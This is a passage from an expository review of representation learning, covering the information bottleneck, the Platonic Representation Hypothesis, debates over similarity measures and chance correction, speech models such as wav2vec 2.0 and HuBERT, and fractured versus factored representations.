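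Regularisation is the other candidate for removing $C$. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. If a weight only carries $C$ forward, the next-token loss never pushes it back up, and it fades to zero. This argument holds for a plain stack of layers. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to its input, so $C$ can pass through without dedicated weights, and the network may need extra weights to remove it. Chen and colleagues appeal to a less direct form of regularisation, a supposed bias of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, towards simple solutions. They treat this bias as equivalent to a positive penalty on $I(X;Z)$, but they assume the penalty without measuring it, and call the resulting objective a conceptual surrogate for the real loss.

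Some trained networks behave as if they were penalized for keeping irrelevant information. Rakelly and colleagues trained encoders on a simple video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. The agent controls the paddle but not the fruit, so an encoder trained to keep inverse information does not need the fruit's position. Its ordinary prediction loss did not penalize keeping the position, but a decoder could recover it only with high error. An agent using this representation learned more slowly and ended with a lower score. These encoders were trained from scratch on a small game, and high decoding error can also mean that the information is still present but harder to decode.

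Evidence from language models fits the reply less well. Conklin and colleagues estimated $I(X;Z)$ and $I(Y;Z)$ at successive stages of pretraining for the OLMo2 models, where $X$ is a short stretch of preceding text and $Y$ a short stretch of following text. In the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the ratio $I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z)$ eventually moved towards 1, where all the information kept about the input is also information about the target. In the model with 1 billion parameters, the ratio moved away from 1 late in training. If limited capacity were the main cause of compression, we would expect the smallest model to compress most efficiently. Perhaps a small model also lacks the capacity to work out which details are irrelevant. Researchers have disputed whether such estimates show a real loss of information ever since *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* reported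 compression in small networks.

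## The case that different objectives lead to similar representations

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data with different objectives become more alike as they grow, because they are all converging on a shared statistical model of reality. For example, the representations of a network that fills in hidden patches of photographs would become more similar to those of a network that predicts the next word of a text. The bottleneck view gives little reason to expect this, since the two networks have different targets and never see the same data. The hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a good enough network recovers the reality that produces them.

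Huh and colleagues compare networks by their *kernels*. A network's kernel is the table of inner products between its representations of every pair of inputs. It shows which inputs the network represents as close together, but not what any single activation stands for, so the hypothesis is about how representations are arranged relative to one another.

### Many tasks, large networks and simple solutions

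The argument from many tasks is compatible with much of the bottleneck view. Every task rules out representations that lack the information it requires. In the earlier toy case with three independent bits, a network whose target depends only on $A$ may drop $B$ and $C$. If it must also predict $B$ and $C$, it has to keep the whole input. Two networks trained on quite different lists of tasks could still have to keep the same information if both lists are long enough. Huh and colleagues add that the usual pretraining objectives already amount to long lists of tasks. Predicting the next token of varied text takes many different skills, and He and colleagues' masked autoencoder gets a new task each time because a new random set of patches is hidden.

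On this reading, the objective still determines what a network keeps, but a network trained on a broad enough objective keeps nearly everything. This is probably the most defensible version of the hypothesis, but it is limited to broad objectives, since a reward for one narrow skill imposes few constraints. Huh and colleagues accept that special-purpose systems might not converge, because shortcuts unconnected to reality may work better for such systems.

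Huh and colleagues' argument from capacity assumes that an objective has a best representation. Small networks may be unable to express it and will miss it in different ways, whereas large networks can get close to it even if their architectures differ. That would explain why networks with the same objective become more alike as they get larger. The argument applies to networks with different objectives only if those objectives have similar best representations. Huh and colleagues state this condition, but whether it holds is the question in dispute.

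Large networks can also fit the same data in more ways than small ones, which should make their representations more varied. Huh and colleagues argue in response that networks are biased towards simple fits, and that this bias gets stronger with size. Chen and colleagues use a similar bias to argue that a model rewarded only for final answers keeps a shortcut and loses the reasoning. The two arguments are compatible because the simplest solution depends on the task, but this means that simplicity favours convergence only when the tasks are already broad.

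The argument so far concerns only information, but a kernel reflects more than that. Stretching a representation along one direction changes its kernel, as it changes CKA, even though no information is lost. Huh and colleagues use a mathematical model to argue for a shared kernel.

### A learner that recovers how often things occur together

Suppose that the world is a sequence of discrete events, and that a camera or a writer can observe each one. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations. Half are positive, meaning that the two observations occurred close together in time, and half are random. The learner has to tell which is which. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a pair $(a,b)$ is positive are $P(a,b)/(P(a)P(b))$, where $P(a,b)$ is the pair's share of all positive pairs and $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ are the shares of $a$ and $b$ among all observations. If the learner estimates the logarithm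 of these odds by the inner product of the two representations, up to a constant $c$, then at its optimum

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c.$$

The *pointwise mutual information* of $a$ and $b$ is the logarithm of the ratio of how often they occur together to how often they would if they were independent. If each makes up 10 per cent of observations and the two together make up 4 per cent of positive pairs, they occur together four times as often as independent events would, so their pointwise mutual information is 2 bits. It is zero if they are independent.

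Suppose that each event produces a unique photograph and a unique sentence. Photographs then occur together exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do sentences. A learner trained only on photographs and one trained only on sentences therefore end up with the same kernel, apart from the constant. The proof also requires a world smooth enough for inner products to reproduce the whole table of pointwise mutual information. To check the idea on real data, Huh and colleagues derived one arrangement of colours from how often colours occur together in small photographs, and others from language models. Both kinds roughly matched how people perceive colours.

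The argument depends heavily on the one-to-one assumption. If captions call both a crimson car and a scarlet car "a red car", the text learner loses the shade and has one vector for both cars, while the vision learner has two. In the other direction, Huh and colleagues ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that when one kind of input carries less information, its representations can align with the others only up to a limit that depends on how much information the two kinds share.

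*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) makes the more basic objection that the distribution of events in the world is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. This seems fair as a criticism of the slogan. Huh and colleagues do give a definite endpoint, the table of pointwise mutual information, but they derived it for a particular kind of contrastive learner and offer it only as one candidate.

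### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, using neighbour overlap with $k = 10$. They grouped the models by how many of 19 other visual tasks a linear probe could solve from their representations. Models that solved many tasks tended to share more neighbours with one another than models that solved few. However, 60 of the 78 were contrastive networks of two standard designs, and networks of the same design differed in their training images, so the comparison varied data at least as much as objectives.

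Huh and colleagues' better-known test compared vision models with language models. They ran 1,024 images from Wikipedia through the vision models and the matching captions through the language models, computed neighbour overlap for every pair of layers, and kept the highest score. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. But the overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

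The training objective still affected how much the models' representations overlapped. CLIP, a vision model trained contrastively to match images with their captions, overlapped more with the language models than the other vision models did. Fine-tuning CLIP to classify photographs reduced this overlap, as one would expect if a narrower task puts fewer constraints on the representations.

Huh and colleagues chose neighbour overlap after CKA showed only a very weak trend, even among models that take the same kind of input. They argued that CKA is too strict because it also depends on exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) objects that performance and similarity are linked only when similarity is measured by neighbour overlap.

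### Correcting similarity scores for chance

In 2026 Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models and asked what scores the networks would get if their representations were unrelated. In that case, each of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours in network B has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of also being among its $k$ nearest neighbours in network A, where $n$ is the number of inputs. The expected neighbour overlap is therefore $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.0098 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, regardless of the networks' width.

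CKA has no such fixed chance level, and wide networks can score as similar even when they are unrelated. Over a finite set of $n$ inputs, each direction in one network will correlate slightly with each direction in the other, and CKA adds up the squares of these correlations. With $d$ independent directions of equal variance in each network, the chance level is roughly $d/n$ as long as $d$ is much smaller than $n$. For 1,024 inputs and 100 directions, that is about 0.1. With 1,000 directions, the approximation no longer holds, and the chance level is close to 0.5.

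Searching over pairs of layers for the highest score inflates it further. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs to compare, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304. The highest score tends to rise by chance as the number of pairs grows, so deeper networks tend to score higher even if no layer in one network is related to any layer in the other.

Gröger and colleagues estimate both effects by shuffling:

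1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, $T$.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network, so that each image goes with a random caption. Use the same shuffle at every layer, recompute all the scores and keep the highest.
3. Repeat the second step a few hundred times.
4. Pool the results with $T$ and set a threshold $\tau$ that at most 5 per cent of them exceed.
5. Report $(T-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if $T$ is below the threshold.

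A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17, and a perfect score stays at 1.

The correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and language model capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For unbiased CKA, a variant that already adjusts for the number of inputs, the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01. For neighbour overlap, it barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure, so the similarity remained, but the correction removed most of the evidence that global similarity, as measured by CKA, grows with capability.

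Further tests suggested that the networks placed the same inputs near each other, but not at the same distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks that match on all distances must also match on neighbours.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats these results as a practical example of what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose an activation is high for horses and also for cows at dusk. Correlation alone cannot settle whether the activation represents "horse" and is sometimes wrong, or represents "horse or cow". Similarity scores rely on such correlations, so a high score does not establish that two networks represent the same thing.

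### Shared categories and lost details

The ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1 per cent, so comparing them is not a very local test. With so few inputs to choose from, two networks may agree on a neighbour because nothing closer is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a car. Given millions of alternatives, a vision model can find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car in any pose. The two networks then choose different inputs, although both are good neighbours.

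Koepke and colleagues measured the overlap between the nearest neighbours of inputs in DINOv2, a vision model that learned from unlabelled images, and in the language model OpenLLaMA. When they enlarged the pool from 1,024 inputs to 15 million, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at $k = 10$, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest neighbour. The overlap was stable when $k$ was kept at 1 per cent of the pool.

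An invented example shows how this pattern can arise. Suppose 20 speakers each read the same 50 sentences, giving 1,000 recordings, and two speech networks both group the recordings by sentence. Within each group, the first network arranges the recordings by voice. The second has discarded the voice completely, so each recording's ten nearest neighbours are in effect a random selection from the 19 others in its group. The expected overlap between the two networks' sets of neighbours is 10/19, or 0.53, more than fifty times the chance level. Yet a probe for the speaker could work on the first network and would fail on the second.

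With 20,000 speakers there are a million recordings, and the overlap at $k = 10$ falls to about 0.0005. At $k = 10{,}000$, again 1 per cent of the pool, it is still 0.50. **Agreement on neighbours does not show that both networks keep the same fine detail**, and at a coarse enough scale they can agree even if one of them has kept none.

The vision and language models that Koepke and colleagues studied both seem to keep fine detail but arrange it differently. They used a language model to write long captions for ImageNet photographs, then compared how different networks ranked the distances between inputs. Within a category, the rankings from six language models correlated at 0.94 to 0.98, so the fine structure is not noise. Across all distances, vision and language models agreed only 51 to 58 per cent as much as different vision models agreed with one another. Longer captions increased the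 agreement, but the gain levelled off between 100 and 250 words.

These comparisons change the kind of input along with the objective. Comparing DINOv2 with CLIP's image encoder is a better test of the objective, since both process images but only CLIP learned by matching them with captions. For this pair and others that share a kind of input, overlap stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 even in the enlarged pools. Changing the objective therefore seems to reduce fine agreement much less than moving from images to text does. This is perhaps the best evidence that the hypothesis holds across objectives, although more than a third of the neighbours still differ.

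The rise in overlap with capability also looks weaker than it did in 2024. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models in the original set-up and examined those that beat the strongest of the 2024 models on at least one benchmark. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the old trend line predicted these newer models' overlap with DINOv2 less accurately than their average did. On two benchmarks closer to next-token prediction, the trend partly continued. Every comparison used the same vision model, so a trend might reappear if vision and language models improved together.

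### Spanning trees and stricter distances

Neighbour overlap is a local measure that ignores exact distances, while CKA is a global measure that depends on them. Either difference could explain why Gröger and colleagues found that the trend in neighbour overlap survived while the trend in CKA largely did not. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two differences with a global measure that ignores exact distances. The method builds a *minimum spanning tree* for each representation, which is the network of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. A tree on $n$ inputs has $n-1$ links, and the score is the share of links that the two trees have in common.

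Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, tree overlap generally rose with model size, even after the shuffling correction. Its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

They then required the distances to match as well. Each shared link counts with weight

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\ln d_A - \ln d_B|}{\tau}\right),$$

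where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are its lengths in the two networks, each divided by a typical large distance in that network, and $\tau$ now sets the tolerance. At $\tau = 1$ the average tree overlap kept 83 per cent of its original value, at 0.1 it kept 35 per cent, and at 0.01 only 5.5 per cent. Neighbour overlap fell almost in step, to 5.8 per cent. The last setting is severe, since a mismatch of 1 per cent already cuts a link's weight to 0.37, and some fall is inevitable under any such weighting. More telling is that the increase with model size flattened as the tolerance shrank. Whether a measure depends on distances seems to matter more than whether it is local or global.

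### Ordering the tests by strength

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that these studies reach conflicting conclusions about the same models partly because they use tests of different strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first also passes the second. For exact agreement, the main tests are as follows, from strongest to weakest.

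| What two networks must share | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| All distances | Endpoint of the idealised learner in Huh and colleagues |
| All distances, up to a common scale | A perfect CKA score, the measure that Gröger and colleagues correct |
| The order of all distances | A perfect rank correlation, as in Koepke and colleagues |
| The nearest neighbours of each input | Neighbour overlap, the original evidence |

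Comparing spanning trees is a weaker test than comparing the order of all distances. It is neither stronger nor weaker than comparing neighbour sets, because two networks can match on either one and differ on the other. The ranking can also fail when the tests allow some error, because a strong test with a loose tolerance may pass networks that a weaker test with a tight tolerance rejects.

The Platonic hypothesis thus makes a claim at the top of the table using original evidence from the bottom. The same comparison weakens the case made by You and colleagues. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88 per cent of the links the trees shared. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures neighbour overlap at $k = 1$. The trees shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but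 this overlap showed no established trend with size.

Shi and colleagues partly agree with Koepke and colleagues about larger pools. A fixed $k$ in a larger pool tests agreement at shorter distances, which explains at least part of the fall in overlap. How steeply it falls depends on the networks. As the pool grew from 256 to 16,384 photographs, the median overlap between vision and language models dropped from 0.091 to 0.0085. The typical slope implies a loss of a little over half for pairs of vision models, but only about 4 per cent for pairs of language models that differed only in their random starting point. Networks can therefore agree at fine scales when their training is nearly the same.

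Their most serious challenge is to the correction itself. Suppose a small language model has a highest CKA score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, while a larger one has a highest score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.40. The corrected scores are 0.375 and 0.33, so the correction reverses the models' order. Shi and colleagues show that the threshold closely follows the largest chance level among all the pairs of layers, and the pair with that chance level need not be the one with the highest real score. They measured how CKA correlates with model size in four families of language models, before and after the correction.

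| Family | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The reversal for LLaMA-1 rests on only three model sizes, which have six possible orderings, so no result from this family could have a $p$-value below one sixth. Shi and colleagues had expected the trend to keep its direction if they corrected each pair of layers before searching for the highest score. It still reversed, to −0.88, so the order of correction and search cannot fully explain the reversal.

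When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, corrected CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families. This supports global convergence, but the result is fragile because it depends on how Huh and colleagues prepare the activations, cutting off extreme values before scaling each vector to unit length. Scaling without the cutoff reversed the middle-layer trend in BLOOMZ, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

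Gröger and colleagues found that the correction eliminated the trend in unbiased CKA, whereas Shi and colleagues found that it changed the trend in the same kind of score by at most 0.06 in any family. This discrepancy is unexplained, but it may arise because Gröger and colleagues pooled several families while Shi and colleagues analysed each separately. For now, the correction has removed much of the evidence for global convergence without providing evidence against it.

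### Two losses that agree on order but not on distance

Huh and colleagues' idealised learner uses one form of contrastive loss. Shi and colleagues prove what happens when a second learner is trained on data from the same world with another form. In their model, the positive partner $x'$ of an input $x$ occurs with probability proportional to $P(x')\exp(K(x,x')/t)$. Here $P(x')$ is how common $x'$ is, $K$ is a fixed table of similarities in which every input has similarity 1 to itself, and the temperature $t$ sets how strongly similarity affects pairing. They also assume that the constant $N$ that makes the probabilities sum to 1 is the same for every $x$. The probability of $x'$ as a partner of $x$ is then $r = \exp(K(x,x')/t)/N$ times its overall probability.

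The first learner uses InfoNCE with a score of $\exp(s/t)$, where $s$ is the inner product of the two representations. The best score is proportional to $r$, as van den Oord and colleagues showed, so for representations of unit length $s$ equals $K$. The second learner minimises the *spectral contrastive loss*,

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{positive}}[s] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}[s^2].$$

A pair occurs $r$ times as often among positive pairs as among random draws, so it contributes in proportion to $-2rs + s^2$, which is lowest at $s = r$. The second learner therefore ends up with the exponential of the similarity, while the first ends up with the similarity itself. Rescaling the second learner's representations to unit length turns $r$ into $\exp((K-1)/t)$.

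For vectors of unit length, the squared distance is $D = 2 - 2K$. Substituting gives the second learner's squared distances in terms of the first's:

$$g(D) = 2\left(1 - e^{-D/(2t)}\right).$$

At $t = 0.1$, $g$ maps squared distances of 0.1 and 1 to 0.79 and 1.99, so a tenfold ratio shrinks to about 2.5. Squared distances above 1 become almost equal, with 2 mapping to 2.00. But $g$ increases with $D$, so both learners order all distances the same way and have the same neighbour sets and minimum spanning trees. They also keep the same information, because $g$ can be inverted exactly. CKA between them still stays below 1 however much data they have. Lowering the temperature of InfoNCE only rescales the distances, whereas changing the loss transforms them nonlinearly.

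This would explain the Aristotelian pattern if trained networks behaved the same way. In computations that met the theorem's conditions, 94 of 96 pairs of learners agreed on the exact order of distances among eight inputs when given about 17 billion training examples, but none did with 270 million or fewer. Shi and colleagues then trained image networks with the two losses on 500,000 images, outside the theorem's conditions. Contrary to the prediction, all 64 pairs failed the test of agreement even on neighbour sets. The best increasing curve between the two sets of distances removed a median of only 15 per cent of the discrepancy left by a straight-line fit, whereas the theorem's curve should have removed all of it.

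For pretrained vision and language models, a curve explained even less of the discrepancy beyond a straight line, with a median of at most 0.12 per cent. These networks differ in which inputs they place closer together, and unevenly stretching or compressing the distance scale cannot account for that.

### Two runs of the same objective

Distances can differ even when the objective and the data are identical. Consider a linear autoencoder with a single number as its representation. The encoder multiplies the input by $e$, the decoder multiplies the result by $w$, and the reconstruction is perfect when $ew = 1$. The loss $L$ depends only on the product, so it has no preference between $e = w = 1$ and $e = 2$, $w = 0.5$. Under gradient descent with very small steps, $e$ changes at the rate $-wL'$ and $w$ at the rate $-eL'$, where $L'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the product.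 The rate of change of $e^2 - w^2$ is then

$$-2ewL' + 2ewL' = 0.$$

Training doesn't change the difference set by the random starting weights. The encoder ends at 1 if that difference is 0, and at about 1.41 if it is 1.5.

The starting weights affect only the scale of the representation if it keeps one direction, and CKA ignores scale, but if it keeps several, they stretch some directions more than others. For example, two runs might keep the same two uncorrelated directions, with equal variances in the first run and one direction stretched to three times the length of the other in the second. CKA between these runs is 0.78, although both reconstruct the input equally well. Shi and colleagues prove that two such runs almost surely have a CKA below 1, and that more data does not bring it to 1.

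Weight decay closes this gap, given enough data. It penalizes $e^2 + w^2$, which for a given product $ew$ is smallest when $e$ and $w$ are equal in size. The scale of each direction then no longer depends on the starting weights. In linear autoencoders without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs passed a strict CKA test at any finite sample size. With weight decay, agreement was reliable with at least 4,096 training examples.

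Image networks with a linear final layer only partly matched the theory. As predicted, weight decay removed the extra disagreement in distances between runs. But at 250,000 images, all 96 pairs of runs without weight decay agreed reliably on neighbours, which Shi and colleagues had predicted would not happen. Small starting weights also worked less well than weight decay, though Shi and colleagues had expected them to work about as well. Still, a low CKA score between networks with different objectives is weak evidence that the objectives caused the difference, unless someone has also compared two runs with the same objective.

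## The case that targets, data and training procedure matter more than the loss

Networks with different objectives usually differ in other ways too, so it is easy to attribute to the loss a difference that something else caused. On the third view, the targets, data and training procedure matter more than whether the loss is contrastive or predictive. The toy case gives some support for this, because changing which bit the positive pairs shared changed whether the monitor could read $B$, even though the loss function stayed the same.

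Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) classify audio models by training objective in their survey *From Objectives to Applications*, but their classification mixes losses with targets. They expect each type of objective to keep its own kind of information. Contrastive training should favour whatever survives changes to the sound, reconstruction should favour acoustic detail, and predicting discrete labels should favour phonetic and semantic categories. They list wav2vec 2.0 under contrastive training and another speech model, HuBERT, under discrete labels. However, the discrete-label type is defined by its targets, and Xu, Fang and colleagues grant that a contrastive network's invariances depend strongly on how its designers alter the recordings.

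### One loss formula with different targets

wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT both learn from recordings without transcripts. Training hides some of a recording's 20-millisecond frames, and the network has to predict a label for each hidden frame from the sound around it. The labels come from an algorithm, not from people. The two networks also share a basic architecture of seven convolutional layers followed by twelve transformer layers. Yet information about words and phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, drops sharply in the last layers of wav2vec 2.0 and not in those of HuBERT. Several researchers had suggested that the loss was responsible.

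Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, write both losses in the same form:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(x,e_c)/\tau)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(x,e_{c'})/\tau)} .$$

Here $x$ is the network's output for a hidden frame, $c$ is the correct label, $e_c$ is a vector representing it, sim is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a temperature. The losses differ only in $C$, the set of candidate labels. HuBERT's predictive loss uses every label. The contrastive loss of wav2vec 2.0 uses the correct label and a sample of labels from other hidden frames in the same recording.

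In principle, this could lead a contrastive network to keep less information about the speaker's voice than a predictive one. Suppose there are 100 labels and each speaker's voice produces only 50 of them, all equally often. Under the predictive loss, identifying the speaker rules out half the labels, which lowers the loss by 1 bit per frame for a network with no other information. Under the contrastive loss, identifying the speaker doesn't lower the loss, because the wrong candidates come from the same speaker.

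The models also get their labels in different ways. For HuBERT, engineers start with a compact description of each frame's spectrum, called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, and use k-means clustering to group similar frames. Each frame's group is its label, which stays fixed throughout the first round of training. They then cluster the trained network's representations, use the new groups as labels, and train a new network from random weights. wav2vec 2.0 trains in one round and learns its labels along with the rest of the network.

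To separate the effect of the loss from that of the targets, Huo and Dunbar trained HuBERT with its standard loss and with a contrastive loss that used 100 wrong candidates per frame. They ran two rounds of training, with one network per loss in each round. Both networks predicted the same 100 acoustic clusters in the first round and the same 500 clusters in the second. The 500 clusters came from the sixth transformer layer of the first-round network trained with the standard loss. Every network received 250,000 updates on 960 hours of English audiobooks.

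They scored each layer with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of activations that correlate most strongly with a set of labels, such as which word is being spoken. The score averages these correlations, giving more weight to the sums that account for more of the representation.

| Round | Source of the targets | Highest word score | Words in the last layers | Speaker in the last layers |
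|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, both losses | Acoustic features | About 0.60, at layers 6 and 7 | Back near the starting level | At its highest |
| Second, both losses | Layer 6 of a first-round network | About 0.66, at layer 9 | Falls much less | Drops clearly |
| Third, predictive loss only | Layer 9 of the second-round network | Higher again | Higher again | Lower again |

Phoneme scores fell steeply after the ninth layer in both first-round networks but in neither second-round network. Changing the loss had no comparable effect on words, phonemes or speakers.

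Training time was another possible explanation, because a second-round network depends on 500,000 updates, including those that produced its targets. Huo and Dunbar therefore trained a wav2vec 2.0 network for 500,000 updates, but its scores still resembled those of the first-round networks.

Within this design, the results are strong evidence that the loss is not the main factor. It is less clear which property of the targets matters, because the number of clusters also rose from 100 to 500 between the first two rounds. The word and speaker scores still changed in the third round, which kept 500 clusters, and this suggests that the source of the targets matters as well as their number. The second-round contrastive network took its labels from a network trained with the predictive loss, so the experiment does not show whether refinement works equally well when every round uses a contrastive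 loss. Huo and Dunbar limit their conclusion to masked-prediction networks of this kind and to the three properties they measured, and they tested only the smaller of the two standard network sizes.

### How targets pass on earlier emphases

Huo and Dunbar suggest that the middle layers develop abstractions that help predict the labels, and that the last layers turn these abstractions back into whatever the labels require. Acoustic clusters do not correspond to words or phonemes, so the last layers of a first-round network lose some of that information. Labels made from a middle layer already reflect its abstractions, so the next network can keep those abstractions through its last layers.

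Clustering can strengthen this emphasis. K-means keeps each vector close to the average of its group, so the groups mostly reflect the directions with the most variance. If speech sounds account for ten times as much variance as the voice, and the two are independent, a split into two groups will divide the frames by sound. The labels will carry almost no information about the voice, so the next network will not need the voice to predict them.

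Huo and Dunbar give two reasons why speaker information in particular fades. The acoustic features in the first round already leave out much of what distinguishes voices. Each training example also contains only one speaker, so the network never compares speakers directly. But the experiment used the same recordings in every round, so the recordings alone cannot explain a decline from one round to the next, and the role of the data remains a hypothesis.

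How quickly targets change may also matter. Labels in wav2vec 2.0 shift with every update, which could make them harder to learn from, while HuBERT's change only between training rounds. *Enhancing BEST-RQ Pseudo-Label Quality through Online Refinement for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes an intermediate scheme for a related model, in which each cluster's centre moves during training to the average of the frames assigned to it.

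### Later tests on speech

de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, repeated the comparison on 831 hours of Dutch, with two runs each of wav2vec 2.0, first-round HuBERT and second-round HuBERT. They measured nine kinds of structure, from acoustics to syntax. wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT looked alike, whereas second-round HuBERT kept higher-level structure in its last layers. Their test recordings all came from one man, so they could not check the result about speakers.

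Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, compared HuBERT's two training rounds after 250,000 updates each. The best layer for identifying phonemes was the fifth in the first round and the ninth in the second. They trained each network only once, and the fifth layer scored less than 0.002 above the next best, so its exact position means little. The broader change across layers is more convincing. The average phoneme score in the top three layers rose from 0.61 at the end of the first round to 0.74 at the end of the second, which ran for 400,000 updates, while scores in the bottom three layers barely changed.

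Their wav2vec 2.0 network learned phonemes well without refined targets. Its best layer scored 0.83, compared with 0.76 for HuBERT's, but wav2vec 2.0 processed almost four times as much audio per update, and Tanibata and colleagues warn against comparing the two models' absolute scores. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) also reports that both models contain substantial information about word identity. Refining the targets seems to affect mainly how far up the network this information persists. The targets also don't explain every change. HuBERT's middle layers became worse at representing absolute pitch in the second round of training, but wav2vec 2.0's middle layers worsened even more during its single round.

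### The same output from differently organised networks

Training procedure can affect a network's internal representations even when the outputs are identical. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same skull. Each takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows everything the network does, and any neuron's activations can be drawn as a picture too. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. The other had the same layered architecture but started from random weights and learned to copy the skull by gradient descent.

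In the bred network, mirror symmetry appears early and later layers build on it. Changing a single weight can open the skull's mouth or make it wink. The copy's neurons form disorderly patterns whose two sides do not match until the output layer, and changing a weight just distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call this a *fractured entangled representation*, fractured because the network handles one regularity in several places, and entangled because features that should vary independently affect one another. They call the opposite a *unified factored representation*.

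Networks that compute the same function can differ in what a probe can read from them. Suppose two networks compute $|x|$, and the first layer of each produces $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$. The unified network adds these numbers in its second layer, which then contains only $|x|$. The fractured network passes both through the second layer and adds them at the output. Both have zero loss, and the target doesn't require either to keep the sign of $x$. A linear probe on the second layer can still read the sign perfectly from the fractured network, but can only guess from the unified one if positive and negative inputs are equally common.

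Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference between the skulls to the order of learning. Picbreeder's visitors found a symmetrical pattern long before anyone saw a skull in it, and its descendants inherited the symmetry. The copy was trained by gradient descent to match the skull from the start. One objection is that the copy might look orderly if its activations were rotated so that each regularity lined up with a single neuron. But the disorder remained when they tried another set of axes and changed weights in random directions.

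A more serious problem is that the two networks differ in more than the order of learning. Picbreeder's algorithm starts with tiny networks, adds neurons and connections over generations, and chooses each neuron's activation function. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced the human visitors with vision-language models. The resulting skull network was less fractured than the gradient-descent copy, but nothing in it cleanly controlled the mouth or eyes. The paper acknowledges in its appendix that this comparison has the same confound. Kumar and colleagues point to an older experiment in which the evolutionary algorithm had to match a fixed picture and produced bloated networks, which suggests that the lack of a fixed goal matters more than the algorithm.

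Later work is more encouraging about gradient descent. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, reset its other weights and retrained it by gradient descent. Many of its neurons became symmetrical, though it never recovered the original organisation. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, kept the search process the same and added a loss term that rewards activations a second network can easily reconstruct. The neurons became more regular, while the pictures stayed nearly the same. This counts against a strong version of the third view, because the extra loss term produced the change without any change in the target.

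In some settings, ordinary training alone also produces a factored representation. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that next-token training on sequences with separate underlying factors leads a transformer to represent each factor separately, even when it has room to represent every combination. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that more data might unify a fractured network. Their evidence from large language models is indirect. For instance, GPT-3 could add up pencils and pens but not chickens and ducks, while GPT-4 no longer failed in this way.

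The difference in organisation does have practical effects. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned both kinds of network to change part of a picture and then restore it. The bred networks preserved the rest of the picture better when the change suited their organisation, such as opening the skull's mouth. When the change was an X on one side of the skull, both kinds forgot a great deal.

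### What the name of a loss can predict

Much of the conflict between the first and third views comes from different uses of the word "objective". Huo and Dunbar use it to mean only the loss. Tishby and colleagues centre their theory on the variable to be predicted, so in their terms, replacing acoustic clusters with clusters from a middle layer changes the objective. The representation also changed, as someone who holds the first view would expect.

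The skulls are harder to explain under the first view, because the copy was trained to match the bred network's exact output. A defender of that view could say that the visitors' choices were also objectives, and that the bred network had satisfied a long series of them. A simpler explanation is that the target only sets the minimum a network must keep. The training procedure influences what else it keeps and how it arranges the information, just as starting weights can change the distances in a linear autoencoder without weight decay.

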